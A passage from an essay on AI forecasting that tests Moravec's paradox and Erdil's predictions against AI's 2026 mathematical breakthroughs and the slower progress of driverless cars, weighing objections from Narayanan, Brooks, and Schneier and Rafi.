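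Benjamin Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so he had an interest in this result, but he says his own numbers were also too low. His rule was to read "in six months" from a company head as six to eighteen months. Car executives' promises in the 2010s were off by much more, and some never came true. Someone who had learned from cars to ignore technology executives would have done badly at predicting AI in 2025 and 2026.

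### Does Moravec's paradox predict anything?

Christiano's point that driving may be harder than science is a version of Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers find reasoning easier than seeing and moving. If the paradox can predict which jobs machines will do next, it would explain why slow progress on driving is weak evidence about progress in mathematics. In December 2024 Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to use it to make such predictions in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil 2024). He starts from the amount of information in the brain, which has about 100 trillion connections between cells. The human genome has only about 3 billion letters, far too few to specify them all. Evolution can't have written our skills into our genes directly, so it must have shaped the brain's layout and its way of learning.

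Like Moravec, Erdil thinks people still beat machines at the skills that evolution had longest to perfect, but he adds that selection for those skills must also have been strong. Communication, for example, is ancient, but he argues that being good at it brought little advantage while everyone else was bad at it. As a practical test, he proposed that the wider the gap between ordinary people and the best at a task, given equal training, the sooner machines should take it over. His reasoning is that strong selection leaves people much alike. Nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as a neighbour's, but some mathematicians may well be ten times as productive as others.

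So Erdil expected AI to automate the reasoning parts of mathematics and science early, including AI research. He expected the same for software engineering, novel writing, music and parts of senior management, but thought the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons would take longer to automate. The researchers surveyed in 2023 had expected the opposite order.

Erdil's estimate of the brain's computing power, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ calculations a second, is at least ten thousand times lower than the one Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used. A single high-end AI chip of 2024 was in that range. If Erdil is nearer the truth, the 16 per cent probability that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave to affordable running costs, the lowest of their ten numbers, is much too low. Nobody can measure the brain's computing power directly, so both estimates are guesses, but cars that drive with modest computers fit Erdil's better.

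### Theorems and traffic cones

Within two years, AI results in mathematics severely tested Erdil's forecast. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved at least 372 long-standing problems within weeks, as reported in the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). A month earlier the same model had taken 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859.

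djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. The 2023 survey's forecast for solving a famous open problem was therefore about 24 years too late.

Nine days before the Riemann proof, California barred Waymo from its freeways because the company's cars had driven into a closed construction zone, a mistake that a driver in the first week of lessons knows to avoid. The ban is a clear example of Moravec's paradox, but it can mislead, because Waymo carried its first public passengers without a driver in 2020, six years before AI solved a famous mathematical problem. AI mastered perception before mathematics if driving in a mapped city counts, but not if the car must be able to drive anywhere.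 Robots' difficulty with handling objects supports the paradox more clearly, since the best household robot of 2026 finished just over half of its chores in unfamiliar homes.

The difference between AI's progress on proofs and on driving is due at least as much to how easily the results can be checked as to evolution. Alpöge's proof came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that people on the internet confirmed it fairly quickly. After 271 million driverless miles, Waymo still can't show whether its cars kill people less often than human drivers do.

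A system can also be useful in mathematics even if it usually fails. OpenAI's agents solved 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems they were set, a success rate of about 9 per cent, and for mathematicians this was among the most productive few weeks in history. A taxi that completed 9 per cent of its trips would be unusable. This is an extreme case of Christiano's point about reliability, and it explains why the slow arrival of driverless cars was such a poor guide to the speed of progress in mathematics.

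None of this refutes Brooks's minimum, because a machine that can prove the Riemann hypothesis but can't get past a row of cones does not have the full range of human abilities. It does show that AI can surprise people before it meets that minimum. The advances don't refute Allyn-Feuer and Sanders either, because they expected stunning progress before 2043 and their definition of AGI requires robots far better than today's. But they had worried that machines as clever as people would be prohibitively expensive, and OpenAI's solutions took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of reasoning by its public models.

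Sceptics who made narrower claims have fared worse. In August 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier and the mathematician Kasra Rafi wrote in *AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* that AI models were nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians. They granted that the models were already producing stunning results at the level of doctoral researchers. The Navier–Stokes solution followed within weeks. Schneier and Rafi's claim could still be true of the parts of a mathematician's job that nobody has set as a problem, such as deciding what is worth proving.

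### Open and closed problems

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticizing AI hype, thinks the paradox is empty. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) he points out that nobody has tested it. A fair test would take a sample of all tasks and compare how hard each one is for people and for machines. Many tasks are easy for both, such as judging how bright a picture is, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or hit songs. AI researchers ignore the easy ones as dull and the hard ones as hopeless. That leaves tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, which fit the paradox only because of how researchers chose them.

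This is a good objection to the paradox as a general law, but a weaker one to Erdil's version, which ranks jobs that people already do for a living. People usually have to be able to do a job to be paid for it, so the list mostly excludes hopeless tasks, and researchers' tastes played no part in choosing it. Erdil's ranking still hasn't had a proper test either. His forecast about mathematics was right, but that is only one success, and language models were already improving at mathematics when he made it.

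Narayanan also warns that Moravec's paradox gives people false comfort about robots. People cited computer vision as a hard problem in the same way until deep learning transformed it in 2012. The ideas behind deep learning were mostly in place before Moravec published his book in 1988, but nobody could have told him then that they would work. Robots' dexterity could make a similar jump without warning, and recent gains from training robots on videos of people make this less far-fetched than it was.

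His own rule is that reasoning is easy for machines in closed domains, where the rules are complete, and hard in open ones, where it takes common sense. He counts law and scientific research as open domains and calls expert-level reasoning there "still very much unsolved". He suggests that one obstacle is the lack of a way to check the work. An AI that plays millions of chess games learns immediately who won each one, but it can't get the same feedback by writing millions of legal arguments.

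The mathematics of 2026 fits the part about checking well, because a proof is the easiest kind of expert work to check, but it fits the rest badly. Narayanan wrote that symbolic reasoning works only in closed and extremely narrow domains, like chess. He was describing older programs, but the contrast between closed and open domains suggests that mathematical research should have been difficult too. Its rules of logic are complete, but they don't determine which idea to try, and the OpenAI results ranged from algebra and geometry to probability. The models also weren't just searching quickly through cases. If they had been, most of their results should have been counterexamples, which a fast search can sometimes find. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results from the previous decade. Narayanan's broader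 claim, that superhuman AI reasoning is a myth, can no longer be defended for mathematics.

There is less evidence about AI's progress on work that can't be checked automatically. An article in Defector argues that AI will move fastest in deductive fields and more slowly in those that depend on experiment, since physicists need a laboratory to decide between two consistent theories. It mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens, the fragments of words that language models process, and failed to produce a realistic quantum theory of gravity. That is weak evidence of a weakness specific to AI, because no physicist has produced one either. A complaint from 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, is stronger evidence. In an open letter after the Navier–Stokes result, which more than 8,000 colleagues also signed, they warned that AI companies were closing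 off lines of research without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. They did not dispute that the problem was solved, but were concerned about work that a proof checker can't assess.

Brooks has a similar reservation for a different reason. In *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does* (Brooks, 2026), published two days after the freeway incident that led to California's ban, he grants that machine learning has had "tremendous success after success". He compares it to steam power, which transformed one industry after another for two centuries but turned out to be no use for aeroplanes. He suggests that current methods may also reach a limit, but doesn't say where or when. In 2019 he had predicted that AGI was at least 30 years away.

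Narayanan instead uses Waymo as an example of how slowly society adopts a technology that clearly works. He writes that the company began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago, and that there was little reason to doubt the cars would one day be viable. He is right that governments had time to prepare. But for most of those years the cars were not reliable enough to drive without a safety driver, so the delay came as much from developing the technology as from adopting it. We can't count on the same notice in fields where a machine's work can be checked in an afternoon and copied for free.
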